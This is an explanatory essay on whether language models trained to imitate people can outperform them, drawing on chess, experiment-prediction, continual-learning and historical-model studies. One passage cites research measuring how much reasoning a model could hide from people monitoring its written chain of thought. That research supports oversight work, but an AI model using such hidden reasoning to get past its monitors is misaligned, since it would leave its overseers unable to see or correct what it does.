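At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as the model learned them. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely option. Suppose that in a chess position, players choose the best move 40% of the time and each of six other moves 10% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and then rescales the results to add up to one, which raises the best move's probability to 0.16/(0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or about 73%.

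| Temperature | Best move | Each of the six others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 4.5% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 0.4% |

Lowering the temperature is like taking a vote among the players, which helps here because they make different mistakes. Suppose instead that half of them fall for the same trap, 40% find the best move and 10% play something else. The probability of the best move then drops to 38% at a temperature of 0.5 and 29% at 0.25. If nobody ever plays the best move, the model won't play it at any temperature.

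In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on real chess games. Using data drawn from about a billion games played on Lichess in 2023, they trained networks of 50 million weights to predict the text of the games one character at a time. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The networks were not given a board, the rules or any player's rating. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish at three levels of strength, and lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

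At a temperature of 0.001, where a network almost always picks the most likely character, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues put the network capped at 1000 at about 1450. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1450 should score about 93% against one rated 1000. The network capped at 1500 did not surpass its cap.

The improvement came from a small number of moves. Stockfish's evaluations showed that lowering the temperature raised the first network's chance of winning by an average of about two percentage points per move, but by more than five points in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until one blunder loses them the game. Since different players blunder in different ways, the most popular move tends not to be a blunder.

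Zhang and colleagues also proved that in their setting a model sampled at a temperature of 1 cannot beat its best teacher, because its average score is the average of the teachers' scores. At low temperatures it can, if always taking the most likely answer beats the best teacher. This requires the teachers to make different mistakes, and they suggest that a lack of diversity explains why the model trained on games capped at 1500 didn't outperform its teachers. In positions that occurred more than a hundred times, players' choices varied most in the games capped at 1000 and least in those capped at 1500. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a noisy version of one rated 2000. The explanation is plausible, but raising the cap changed the players' skill as well as their diversity, so an experiment that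 varied only diversity would be more convincing.

Abreu and colleagues later ran a cleaner test of averaging, using invented facts that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. They simulated 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right and made independent errors about the rest. A small language model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to the experts'.

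These results refute the general rule that an imitator can't outperform the people it copies, but they don't show that it can go far beyond the best humans. By Stockfish's estimate, the network capped at 1000 would still lose more games than it won against the engine's weakest tested setting. The gain from averaging also shrank as the teachers improved, which is the opposite of what a model learning from grandmasters would need. Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors is no evidence that a model could find solutions that a human expert couldn't.

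### Combining knowledge and reaching harder cases

A model can outperform the people it predicts by combining what experts in different fields know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test split evenly between the fields, each scores 60%. If 80% of the text about each field comes from the expert in that field, a model that reproduces their answers in proportion scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78%. It beats both of them even at a temperature of 1. The proof by Zhang and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question.

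The advantage disappears if both people write equally often about everything. Abreu and colleagues found that their model did better when the simulated experts kept to what they knew. With enough such experts, it answered almost every question correctly, even when each expert knew only 10% or 1% of the facts. Combining experts' knowledge this way lets a model know about more subjects than any individual does. In any one field it is still only as good as the specialists, and a panel of the same specialists could match it.

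Generalisation is how a model could outperform all the experts it learned from. To test this, Abreu and colleagues asked a model questions that required one fact from each of two experts. For example, if one expert knows who runs a company and another knows where that person was born, neither can say where the head of the company was born. The model had learned nearly all the single facts and had practised on 80,000 two-step questions that a single expert could answer. It scored 34% on questions that required facts from two experts, against 20% for a simple guessing rule. Its score rose to over 60% when the researchers let it write out the intermediate step. This lets the model recall two facts in turn, each of which some expert knew, so much of the improvement comes from combining knowledge rather than generalising.

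Chess researchers have since tested generalisation by leaving situations out of the training data. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tested a model on boards very different from those it had trained on and found that it could recombine what it had learned. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes models trained on games without checks, then tested on positions where the player has to answer one. As the network grew from 9.7 million to 163 million weights, its score for legal replies rose from 0.45 to 0.52. A 9.7-million-weight network that had trained on replies to check scored 0.85, so the seventeenfold increase in size closed only a small part of the gap.

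*Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) describes KinGPT, a model with 25 million weights that can only solve chess puzzles. On a large sample of beginner puzzles, it outperformed recent open-source language models trained on chess. A high puzzle score can therefore come from matching patterns, without any wider understanding of the game.

Answering a check and joining two known facts are also modest extensions of what people already do. Abreu and colleagues say their three routes do not cover the discovery of new skills. Historical models are one way to look for such discovery. AI systems proved theorems in 2026 that no person had proved, but they had learned by reinforcement learning as well as by prediction.

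### Predicting the results of experiments

Researchers can test Yudkowsky's example of the results section. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Luo, Rechardt and colleagues took 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and wrote a second version of each with a different result, for instance by turning an increase into a decrease. When 171 neuroscientists tried to pick out the real abstract, they were right 63.4% of the time, and answers from those who claimed the most expertise on an item were right 66.2% of the time. Fifteen language models averaged 81.4%. The researchers counted whichever version had the lower perplexity as the model's choice, so the models didn't have to answer in words.

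Base models did better than their chat versions, so the ability comes from pretraining. The models are unlikely to have memorised the answers, because a small model trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, without the test items, also beat the experts. Accuracy fell sharply when the models were given only the altered passages, which suggests that they also used the background and methods. This is good evidence that a model trained only to predict text can outperform professionals at a judgment that matters to them.

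It is weaker evidence of scientific insight, because the model was given both possible results and only had to assign one a higher probability than the other. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that small GPT-2 models trained on scientific text in reverse order matched or outperformed the neuroscientists. A small network can therefore learn whatever the test measures from patterns that remain when the text is reversed.

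Models lose most of their lead when they have to produce the answer themselves. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. Some were multiple-choice, and others required a number or a written prediction. Models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts about 20%. The experts were much better at recognising which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on experiments they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% throughout. Luo and colleagues found that models' confidence did track accuracy, but they calculated confidence from differences in perplexity, whereas Sehwag and colleagues asked the models for their own assessment. A model may therefore contain information about its reliability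 that is missing from its stated assessment.

*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* reports a similar result on a larger scale, covering 70 American survey experiments with 469 measured effects. GPT-4 simulated the participants' answers and predicted the effects about as accurately as pooled human forecasts did, though it consistently overestimated their size. The correlation between predicted and measured effects remained high for studies that were still unpublished when its training data ended. Most individuals can't predict as accurately as a pool of forecasters, but averaging individual forecasts would produce about the same accuracy as GPT-4.

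The newest systems predict the results of experiments better than chance, but they are still often wrong. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), models proposed changes to machine-learning programs and predicted the effect of each change before anyone ran it. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the change correctly for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results. The study didn't compare Claude with people, so it doesn't show whether the model would beat an experienced engineer.

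In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents up to eight hours, a computer and web access to rank the outcomes of laboratory experiments. A perfect ranking scored 1, and random rankings averaged 0. The best agent scored 0.478 on the public tasks. This probably understates the agents' general ability, since the researchers chose many of those tasks partly because they were hard for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve of the thirteen agent set-ups also did better than chance on unpublished experiments, whose results they could not have looked up.

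The agents' rankings agreed with one another (average correlation 0.52) more than with the measurements (0.33). Voting removes mistakes only when the agents make different ones, so it would help little here. Running GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort took nearly five times as long as at medium effort and did not improve its score.

Training on actual results seems more promising. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked models to predict which of two AI research ideas had performed better in published tests. GPT-4.1 did about as well as a coin toss. After the researchers trained it on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons and gave it a tool for finding papers, it chose correctly 77% of the time. This was still supervised prediction, but the model learned to predict experimental results rather than people's guesses about them.

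On 45 harder pairs, the system got 29 right, while majority votes of five specialists got 22 right, no better than chance. When Wen and colleagues counted only the best specialist on each topic, the humans got 27 right, two fewer than the system. It is also unclear how much higher any predictor could have scored, since some experimental results depend on unpredictable noise.

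## Can a model learn by imitation how to keep learning?

Byrnes expects language models to remain incapable of continual learning. He argues that a model trained by imitation can copy what people have already learned but not the process by which they keep learning.

### Copying a learner

Byrnes starts with systems that clearly learn, such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. AlphaZero began with random weights and played against itself, while its training procedure kept changing the weights so that it would choose better moves. Such a system has a rule for choosing the next action and a rule for changing the weights, and it gets better the longer it runs. Byrnes puts the human brain in the same class.

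In an earlier debate, Byrnes imagined training a transformer to predict AlphaZero's recorded games, from its first random moves up to a chess rating of 2500, about grandmaster level. The transformer's weights are then frozen, and it continues alone. Byrnes supposed that AlphaZero itself would have reached 3500. By the usual rating formula, a player at 3500 scores about 99.7% against one at 2500. He feels very strongly that the frozen transformer would not improve that much. Copying AlphaZero as it was at 2500 is easy, but to copy its later improvement, the transformer would have to work out what millions of further weight updates would have done to a different network. It would have to do this using only its activations, the temporary numbers that a network computes as it processes an input.

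Byrnes grants that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could learn by imitation how to keep learning, because it could consider every possible program as an explanation of the recorded moves, including AlphaZero's own learning algorithm. A real transformer can only find whichever of its own possible settings best fits those moves. In practice, he says, the only way to find out what millions of steps of a learning algorithm produce is to run them and let the weights change, in which case that algorithm, rather than imitation, is doing the learning.

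Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. He argues that a language model can imitate a hypothetical person, Joe, as he is today or as he would be after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. But it can't imitate the month of study itself, or at least not in a way that would carry over to a field nobody has written about. Byrnes accepts that a model's activations can reproduce a few steps of weight updating, so the disagreement is about how much learning they can reproduce.

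One participant in the earlier debate argued that a language model could do in text what AlphaZero does. A context window of 200,000 tokens holds about 200 Go positions, so the model could write out possible continuations, correct its estimates of who is winning, and then train on the corrected estimates. Byrnes had no particular objection, because that training would change the model's weights.

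### The linear algebra textbook

Byrnes's best-known illustration is a thought experiment in which developers train a language model on text from which they have removed linear algebra and everything that builds on it. They then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions whose answers aren't in the books, or develop the subject further.

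His reason is that a transformer has a fixed stack of layers, which each token passes through in order. A layer can use what the layers below it computed for this token and earlier ones, but nothing from the layers above. The longest chain of dependent steps in one pass is therefore limited by the number of layers, however long the text is.

The ideas of linear algebra also build on one another. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, so a reader can't understand it without knowing what a matrix is and how it acts on a direction. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has 60 layers and needs 15 of them to build each new concept on the one before. It can then build only four concepts in a row in one pass, and it can't get to the fifth however well the textbook explains it. A student doesn't have this problem because her brain changes as she reads.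 After a few weeks she is familiar with matrices and can start the chapter on eigenvectors.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made the limit precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They measured the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step, such as a written chain of thought, because they wanted to know how much reasoning a model could hide from people monitoring its text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound of 21,235 steps for one of Google's Gemma 4 models on a text of 256,000 tokens. These steps are much smaller than layers, and nobody knows how many it takes to understand what an eigenvector is. The measure therefore confirms that a limit exists but doesn't show whether understanding linear algebra would exceed it.

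The limit also depends on the network's design. For DiffusionGemma, a related model that doesn't write strictly one token at a time, the same calculation gives a limit of 608,016 steps if people can't interpret what the model passes from one round of processing to the next. Some readers of Byrnes's post concluded that his argument is really about the standard transformer, since an imitator with a different architecture might be able to keep learning for much longer. Byrnes accepts this in principle for a network with an enormous internal memory, but doesn't believe training would ever find the right settings in practice.

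### Can notes replace changes to the weights?

A model that writes out its reasoning can compute over many passes, because each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass. A model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out up to 60,000 layers of computation in sequence. One commenter therefore suggested that a model could work out what a matrix is, write itself a good explanation, and build on that explanation later.

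Byrnes replied that the explanation is just more text. The model's notes and the textbooks together form an "extended textbook", and the model has to make sense of it with the same weights and the same number of layers for every new token. If no textbook can explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that lacks the earlier concepts, a textbook with the model's own notes at the end can't either. He compares this to a long line of capable adults from a century before linear algebra existed, each of whom works on the problem for one hour and leaves notes for the next. He thinks they would never succeed, because each of them would need far more than an hour to absorb the ideas already in the notes.

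The commenter answered that the model doesn't really start afresh, because it keeps the activations it computed for earlier tokens and can use them when it processes later ones. A stored representation of a new concept can affect the choice of the next token in much the same way as a change in the weights. Another reader pointed out that the activations stored at a low layer contain only the results of the few layers below it, and that the results of deep processing are available only to high layers. The model has to put those results into words to make them available to low layers again, and one token from a vocabulary of about 200,000 carries less than 18 bits of information. The commenter agreed, but thought that words might be enough.

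He also expected reinforcement learning to help, because a model that learns during a long task earns more reward. Training could favour models that write explanations suited to their own early layers, try several versions, and notice when a passage hasn't made sense and look for a better one. He said this might be messy and extremely inefficient, but so was the human invention of linear algebra. He doubted that automating AI research would require a conceptual leap of that size, because the fields it draws on already have well-developed concepts.

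Byrnes was not persuaded. He extends his claim to any training that leaves the weights fixed afterwards, including reinforcement learning. He says that a model could in principle carry out any computation by following written instructions, but so could a person who had no idea what the computation was about.

The replies defeat the argument from depth taken by itself. Depth limits what a model can do in one pass, but the model doesn't need to grasp a whole subject in one pass to take the next useful step. In long multiplication on paper, for example, each line is easy to read even though the whole calculation is too long to do at once. Byrnes still has an empirical claim, that genuinely new concepts can't be boiled down into text that a model can absorb so quickly. His evidence is indirect. Developers spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, some people doing very original work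 report that models fall back on familiar ideas, and models struggle in large private codebases with their own conventions. All of this would also be true if models could learn from context, but inefficiently. Byrnes wrote that nobody had run the linear algebra experiment. The closest approximation is models trained only on old texts.

If reinforcement learning produced a model that could master a new field from its own notes, Byrnes would be wrong about fixed weights but still right that imitation alone had not taught the model to do it.

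### Training on records of learning

DeepMind researchers have tried using imitation to teach a model how to learn. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran reinforcement learning on many small tasks and saved the full record of each run, from the first random attempts to success. They trained a transformer to predict each action from the record up to that point. Because the recorded agents kept improving, the transformer had to predict their improvement to predict their actions well. The researchers then froze its weights and gave it new tasks, with only its own recent actions and rewards in the context window.

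| Task | What the agent has to find |
|---|---|
| Bandit | which of 10 levers tend to pay, in 100 tries |
| Dark Room | an invisible goal on a 9 × 9 grid, or 17 × 17 in a harder version |
| Key-to-Door | an invisible key and then an invisible door on a 9 × 9 grid |
| Watermaze | a hidden platform in a three-dimensional maze, from images |

The transformer improved from one attempt to the next in all of these tasks. In Key-to-Door, it came close to the best possible score even though its training covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of key and door. A second transformer, trained only on recordings of agents that had already mastered their tasks, failed to explore or improve in most of them, so the first transformer's ability to improve came from the records of learning. The first transformer learned strictly by imitation, because it was trained only to match recorded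 actions, although the agents it copied had learned from rewards.

Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* that the transformer had probably learned something much simpler than reinforcement learning. The Dark Room tasks differ only in the position of the goal, so the agent can wander about until its context contains an attempt that ended in a reward, and then it only has to go back to where that attempt ended. The same rule explains why the second transformer failed. Every attempt in its training data succeeded, so it never saw what to do after a failure. Marks would have been impressed by an agent that trained on Dark Room and then learned a really different task, such as collecting keys to unlock boxes.

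A slightly longer version of this rule would also solve Key-to-Door. The bandit result is harder to dismiss. The odd-numbered levers usually gave rewards in training and the even-numbered ones in the test, so a fixed preference for certain levers would have failed. But the algorithm the transformer copied there needs little more than a count and an average for each lever. One of Byrnes's commenters reported a similar result with a small network of a different design, which imitated the same algorithm over 50 tries and then kept learning up to the hundredth. Imitation can evidently teach a learning rule simple enough to run in a network's activations, but Byrnes's doubts are about learning that builds on itself over millions of steps.

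To separate the two, he suggested cutting off the recordings well before the teacher had finished improving and seeing whether the student went on to outperform everything in them. He found no such result in the papers he had read on the method. In Laskin and colleagues' experiments, the student learned from fewer attempts than its teachers, but the teachers ended up slightly better.

The method is difficult to extend to harder problems. The transformer needed a context long enough to hold two to four complete attempts, and Laskin and colleagues call this the main limitation because attempts at most interesting tasks are long. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues, 2024) adds that the method needs large, carefully prepared datasets and that its training can be unstable.

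### Writing new information into the weights

Byrnes's argument assumes that the weights stay fixed, so it would not apply if developers changed them while the model was in use. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, describes a way to write a document into a model's weights in less than a second.

The method builds on an older one called context distillation. A model first answers questions with a document in its context window. Training then adjusts a copy of the model, which doesn't have the document, until it gives the same answers. If $c$ is the document, $x$ a question and $y$ an answer, training looks for new weights $\theta_c$ that minimise the average of

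$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta}(y \mid x, c)\,\|\,p_{\theta_c}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the original weights. KL is the same divergence that appears in the loss of a language model, and it reaches zero when the copy answers exactly as the original did with the document in front of it. Done this way, each document requires its own training run, which took more than 100 seconds even for short passages.

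Charakorn and colleagues instead trained a second network to read a document and directly produce the change to the weights. The change takes a compact form called LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. A 2,000 by 9,000 matrix holds 18 million numbers, but a change of the size they used takes only 88,000 numbers to specify.

The researchers tested this mainly on a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B. On questions about short passages, the model's score using its changed weights was 82.5% of its score with the passage in its context window. On long documents it reached about 85% in one test but only about half in two others. It could recall a number hidden in a text of 40,000 tokens almost perfectly, although its context window holds only 8,000. The main side effect was interference with other knowledge. When the researchers stored a single irrelevant sentence in the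 weights and then asked ordinary questions, the model scored 0.096, compared with 0.201 when the sentence was in its context window.

Doc-to-LoRA changes when the model learns, but the objective is still imitation. The model learns to copy its own answers, and the goal is at most the understanding it already had with the document in its context. If the model misunderstood a linear algebra textbook in its context, this method would store its misunderstanding. A promising variation would store the first chapter, have the model read the second with the changed weights, and continue through the book, which is roughly what Byrnes says a student does. Charakorn and colleagues' experiments don't test this, because their system processes the parts of a long document independently.

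When a commenter brought up Doc-to-LoRA, Byrnes called the ideas cool but said they weren't what he meant by continual learning. He would count a system that kept training on its own new ideas as continual learning, since its weights would keep changing, but he doesn't expect language models to succeed that way. He argues that something has to decide which ideas are worth keeping, and that if the system keeps whatever seems right, its errors will accumulate.

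An older worry is that each new lesson might overwrite earlier ones. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that this is now a much smaller problem because large pretrained models forget less. Developers already train models in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage erased the one before. According to the essay, cumulative learning is a greater weakness. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, but language models trained on an enormous number of tasks still can't reliably learn an entirely new field as easily.

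### How much do current systems learn from experience?

Researchers have begun to measure whether AI agents improve over a series of related tasks. The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. In one engineering task, the first level is to list the bug fixes that affect a processor design, and later levels use that list to repair the design and warn customers. The agents' weights stayed fixed, but the agents could keep notes and other records from one level to the next. To pass a level, an agent had to meet every item on a checklist, about 27 on average, and a failure ended the task. The best system, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks. These figures include a second try after feedback, which added a median of 5.3 percentage points across the systems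 tested.

This test is hard, but it doesn't distinguish learning during the test from existing ability. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reached would pass about 46% of the levels and finish about 24% of the tasks, which is close to the best result. Since the levels get harder, the best agent may have learned just enough to keep up, or it may have been good at the work from the start.

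*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of experience by running each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once without. It reports the gain as a share of the largest gain possible. If a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and a perfect score is 1, its gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. In one of the six subject areas, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels. It should need fewer searches as it learns how the database is organised, but halfway through, the organisation changes and some of what it has learned goes out of date.

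The simplest approach, keeping the whole history in the context window, had the highest gain, 25.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table compares it with a notepad that the model maintains and two dedicated memory systems, Mem0 and ACE.

| Model | Whole history | Own notes | Mem0 | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | 20.2% | 8.6% |
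| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | not tested | not tested |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context works better than dedicated memory systems, although one such system, Mem0, did just as well with GPT-5.4. The positive gains show that models with fixed weights can learn something useful from experience. But two of the three models gained less from their own notes than from the full history, so the skilled note-taking that Byrnes's critics hoped for did not yet appear. Agents also tended to hold on to early mistakes after feedback had contradicted them. In the area that required combining evidence from several medical studies, even the top-ranked system learned almost nothing.

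*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) extends this kind of test to agents that run machine-learning experiments, measuring whether their earlier projects improve later ones. Such tests can't settle whether imitation is enough, because the commercial models in them were also trained with reinforcement learning. The tests are also short compared with the learning Byrnes has in mind. The sequences in *Continual Learning Bench* contain only tens of problems. Asawa and colleagues also did not test any method that updates the model's weights.

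## Can a model trained only on old texts reach later ideas?

Alison Gopnik, a Berkeley psychologist who studies how children learn, argues that language models pass on what people already know without adding to it. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) compare the models to writing, print and libraries, which do the same. A culture needs imitation to pass on skills and innovation to create them, and they argue that innovation comes from contact with a changing world.

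They count some inference as imitation, as well as copying. For example, someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can work out that a taller ladder will reach a higher one, and they call this imitation because it stays close to what is already known. Innovation goes well beyond what is known, and they doubt that text and images alone are enough to produce it. They accept that systems that act on the world, including some trained by reinforcement learning, may come closer.

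### Drawing a circle without a compass

Yiu and colleagues tested the idea with everyday objects. In one problem, participants chose whether to use a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. The teapot works because its base can be traced, while the ruler is associated with compasses but doesn't help. In a control task, participants chose which of the same objects goes best with a compass, and the expected answer was the ruler. The researchers tested 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models.

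| | Chose the associated object in the control task | Chose the useful object in the innovation task |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (2023) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Guessing at random would score 33%. The lowest-scoring model did far worse, so it wasn't guessing. It probably chose the associated object, as Gopnik's account predicts.

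The model scores are now out of date. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, wrote 20 new problems with four options each, two of them misleading associations. GPT-4o scored 85% when it assessed each object in writing before choosing, less than a point below the human average. When it had to name an object straight away, it scored about 12 points lower than people, so the 2023 test, which didn't ask for written reasoning, may have understated what the models could do. Gjerde and colleagues also questioned how Yiu and colleagues had interpreted the gap between GPT-4 and children. GPT-4 was 9.3 points behind the children, but the children were 10.5 points behind the adults, and nobody concluded from that second gap that children can't innovate.

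When asked how to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife, GPT-4o did tend to pick the wrong tool, a peeler, while 80% of people picked a ruler. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to learn that a ruler can cut soft food without having handled one.

Choosing an object from a short list is a modest kind of innovation. Yiu and colleagues also used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when someone puts certain blocks on it. They invented the machine and the word so that nobody could rely on what they had been told. Four-year-olds found the rule by trying blocks, but language models given a description of the children's trials did not. Some of the models cited the team's published papers on blicket detectors as the source of their answers. Two reinforcement learning algorithms also did poorly, so the result doesn't show that imitation in particular caused the failure.

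### Why remove everything after a date?

The blicket papers are a small example of a general problem, in that a modern model has usually read about the discovery a researcher wants it to make. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured this effect by testing an open model with 20 billion weights on pairs of competing explanations from three episodes in the history of science and two invented ones. The model had to say which explanation reinterpreted the existing picture. It was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% with the names disguised, where chance is 50%. The exception was Einstein's relativity against Lorentz's aether, which it got right every time even with the names disguised. It may have judged that case on its merits or recognised one of the most retold stories in physics.

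Restricting what a modern model can look up doesn't stop it from recalling later ideas it saw in training. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) tests whether AI can anticipate the questions astronomers went on to ask. It controls every document the model retrieves but treats what is already in the weights as an unsolved threat. A historical model avoids this problem if its training data contains nothing written after the chosen date, because it can't have memorized later ideas.

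Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed the most ambitious version of this test. Developers would train a model on what people knew up to about 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO*, he calls this a good test for AGI and says that today's systems "clearly would not be capable" of passing it. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he was still recommending the test later in 2026, when he expected AGI in two to three years.

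His colleague Tom Zahavy thinks language models would fail for a structural reason. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction draws a rule from many cases, and abduction proposes a new explanation, often from very little data. Zahavy accepts that a model given Einstein's premises could derive the consequences of general relativity, but not that it could arrive at those premises itself. As *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) summarises his historical argument, Newtonian physics faced no decisive crisis when Einstein began, so there was no large body of data that contradicted it and could be compressed into a better law. Einstein started by imagining what an observer in a falling elevator would feel, and Zahavy doubts that a system without bodily experience can do the same.

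A 1911 cutoff doesn't test Zahavy's claim very well. Einstein had published the idea behind the elevator, that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, in 1907, and he used it again in a 1911 paper on the bending of light. A model trained on everything published up to 1911 would already have the idea and would need to find the mathematics for it. That is still enormously hard, but a 1906 cutoff would be a better test. The 1911 version is also a very hard test of whether text can lead to new ideas at all, since nearly every physicist alive then would have failed it.

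### A model from 1930

The largest historical model described so far is talkie-1930, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The team also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on text from the web. Researchers can compare the two to tell which weaknesses come from the old texts and which any model of that size would have.

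On standard tests, talkie does worse than its twin. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 closes about half the gap, and the two perform similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy.

To see how well talkie anticipates the future, Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how improbable each one was according to the model, in bits per byte (the training loss in base-2 logarithms, divided by the length of the text). Improbability rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The rise confirms that the cutoff had an effect, but improbability is a poor measure of foresight, because a sentence about a satellite launch contains unfamiliar words as well as unforeseen news. Pairing each event with a false alternative, as in the neuroscience test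 where models had to pick the real abstract, would remove much of that problem.

Levine and colleagues also tested whether a model that had never read about digital computers could write programs. They used HumanEval, a standard set of short Python programming problems. The models saw a few randomly chosen Python functions in the context window and had 100 attempts at each problem, which counted as solved if any attempt worked. The team charted the scores without giving exact figures, on a scale that ends at 25%. The historical models scored far below the modern ones, though they improved slowly with size.

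In one problem that Talkie solved, it was given a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, so that "a" becomes "f". Talkie had to write the decoding function, and did so by repeating the encoding function with a minus sign in place of a plus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some grasp of inverse functions. They also report that every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples.

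Allowing a hundred attempts is generous, because a model with a 1% chance of success on each independent try would solve a problem at least once 63% of the time. The idea of undoing a shift cipher is also ancient, so talkie only had to express it in a new notation. Because people gave talkie examples of the new subject, the test is closer to Byrnes's thought experiment about learning linear algebra from textbooks in the context window than to Hassabis's.

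### Asking an 1899 library about quantum physics

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tested directly whether a model could reach famous discoveries in physics. For his Machina Mirabilis project, he trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion weights, on about 22 billion tokens of text meant to date from before 1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that draws on reporting by *Nature*, describes the results. Hla gave the model observations that physicists of the time could have made, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He also gave it the elevator thought experiment. In one answer about the photoelectric effect, the model described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon.

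The model didn't develop the thought, and most of its answers were failures that imitated the style of old physics books. The good answer is also less impressive than it looks, because Newton had described light as a stream of particles and nineteenth-century authors still discussed his view, so the model could have found the words in its reading. Einstein added in 1905 that the energy of each packet depends on the light's frequency, and that this explains the measurements. The elevator prompt gave the model the step that Zahavy considers out of reach. Even asking about the photoelectric effect was a hint, since in 1899 nobody knew which of many oddities would overturn physics.

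In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) focused more on dating their training text accurately than on testing for discoveries. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.2 billion weights and was trained on 54 billion tokens printed between 1700 and 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. They tested several historical models on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, most with four options.

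| Model | Latest text | Weights | School science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% |
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% |

Modern wording accounts for some of the gap. When the researchers rewrote a separate common-sense test in the prose of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. But TypewriterLM answers little more than a third of school science questions correctly, when guessing would get about a quarter. A model that weak was always unlikely to find quantum mechanics, so its failure is almost no evidence about whether learning by prediction limits what a model can discover.

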